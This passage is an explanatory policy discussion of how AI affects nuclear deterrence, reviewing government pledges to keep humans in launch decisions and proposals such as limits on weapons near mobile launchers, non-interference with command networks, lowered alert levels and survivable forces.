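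*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States instead make itself more resilient and learn to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. For a nuclear force, this could mean better decoys and more backup communications. These measures would help no matter who won the AI race, and a state could adopt them without knowing exactly how advanced its rival was.

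### What governments have promised

By June 2025, according to Chernavskikh and Palayer, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they intended to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly committed to human control of nuclear weapons in July 2022, before a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them.

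Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not Russia, as having made commitments of this kind. In August 2026 they still regarded automated Russian nuclear use as a serious possibility. The existing commitments are political statements that outsiders would find very hard to check, because a government could change the software without moving any missiles.

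In 2020 SIPRI proposed that nuclear-armed states agree on concrete limits to AI in their nuclear forces and work together on AI safety. A promise to keep a person in the launch decision is much narrower, because a state could still use AI in early warning, where a mistake could mislead that person, and to search for another state's submarines and launchers.

Such a promise makes accidental war less likely, but it doesn't make any state's retaliatory forces more likely to survive a first strike. China's launchers would be just as easy to find if an American president had to approve every strike on them. A state that fears losing its leaders might even see human control as a weakness in its own forces, because it rules out automatic retaliation after those leaders are dead.

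### Measures that would make retaliation more secure

Geist and Lohn suggest agreements to keep certain weapons away from mobile launchers. A launcher moving at 40 km/h takes just over four minutes to leave the lethal radius of a 100-kiloton warhead aimed at its last known position. A cruise missile at 900 km/h covers about 65 kilometres in that time, so one fired from within that distance could destroy the launcher with a single warhead. If the missile had to come from 600 kilometres away, it would take 40 minutes to arrive, and by then the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 2,200 square kilometres. Covering that area would take up to 135 warheads.

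This measure would protect launchers even from an attacker with excellent AI, provided the attacker couldn't redirect its missiles in flight. States could also verify it more easily than a limit on software, because ships, aircraft and missile batteries are visible. It would be less useful against stealthy aircraft, and faster missiles would have to stay farther away. A similar agreement could keep attack submarines out of the areas where missile submarines patrol, but a navy that could verify compliance might also be able to find the missile submarines the agreement was meant to protect.

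States could also promise not to interfere with each other's nuclear command networks, as suggested in Boulanin's volume. This would address the fear of losing control in a crisis, but spying on a network and preparing to attack it can look the same. The promise would be more convincing if each side also had backup communications that would work even if the other broke its word.

Frank Sauer, another contributor, recommends that states lower alert levels and pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, so that leaders have more time to check a warning. These measures suit a state whose submarines would survive an attack, but they could make a state that relies on silos feel less secure. Before adopting them, that state would need forces that could survive an attack without being launched on warning.

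Rickli wants nuclear powers to tell each other clearly and accurately about their AI capabilities. This could correct exaggerated fears, but a state with a good tracking system has little reason to reveal how it works, and a state with a poor one would struggle to prove that it is poor. Openness about hardware is more practical. Geist and Lohn's workshop participants pointed out that even if states can't control AI, they could monitor and limit other things AI needs, such as the aircraft and satellites that carry sensors.

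A state can protect its forces without waiting for an agreement. Decoys, tunnels, quieter submarines and reserve command posts all make retaliation more likely to survive, and most pose little new threat to a rival. Geist and Lohn note that a state confident of fooling its rival's AI might trust its retaliation again, though that confidence could be misplaced if the rival's AI was much better than its own.
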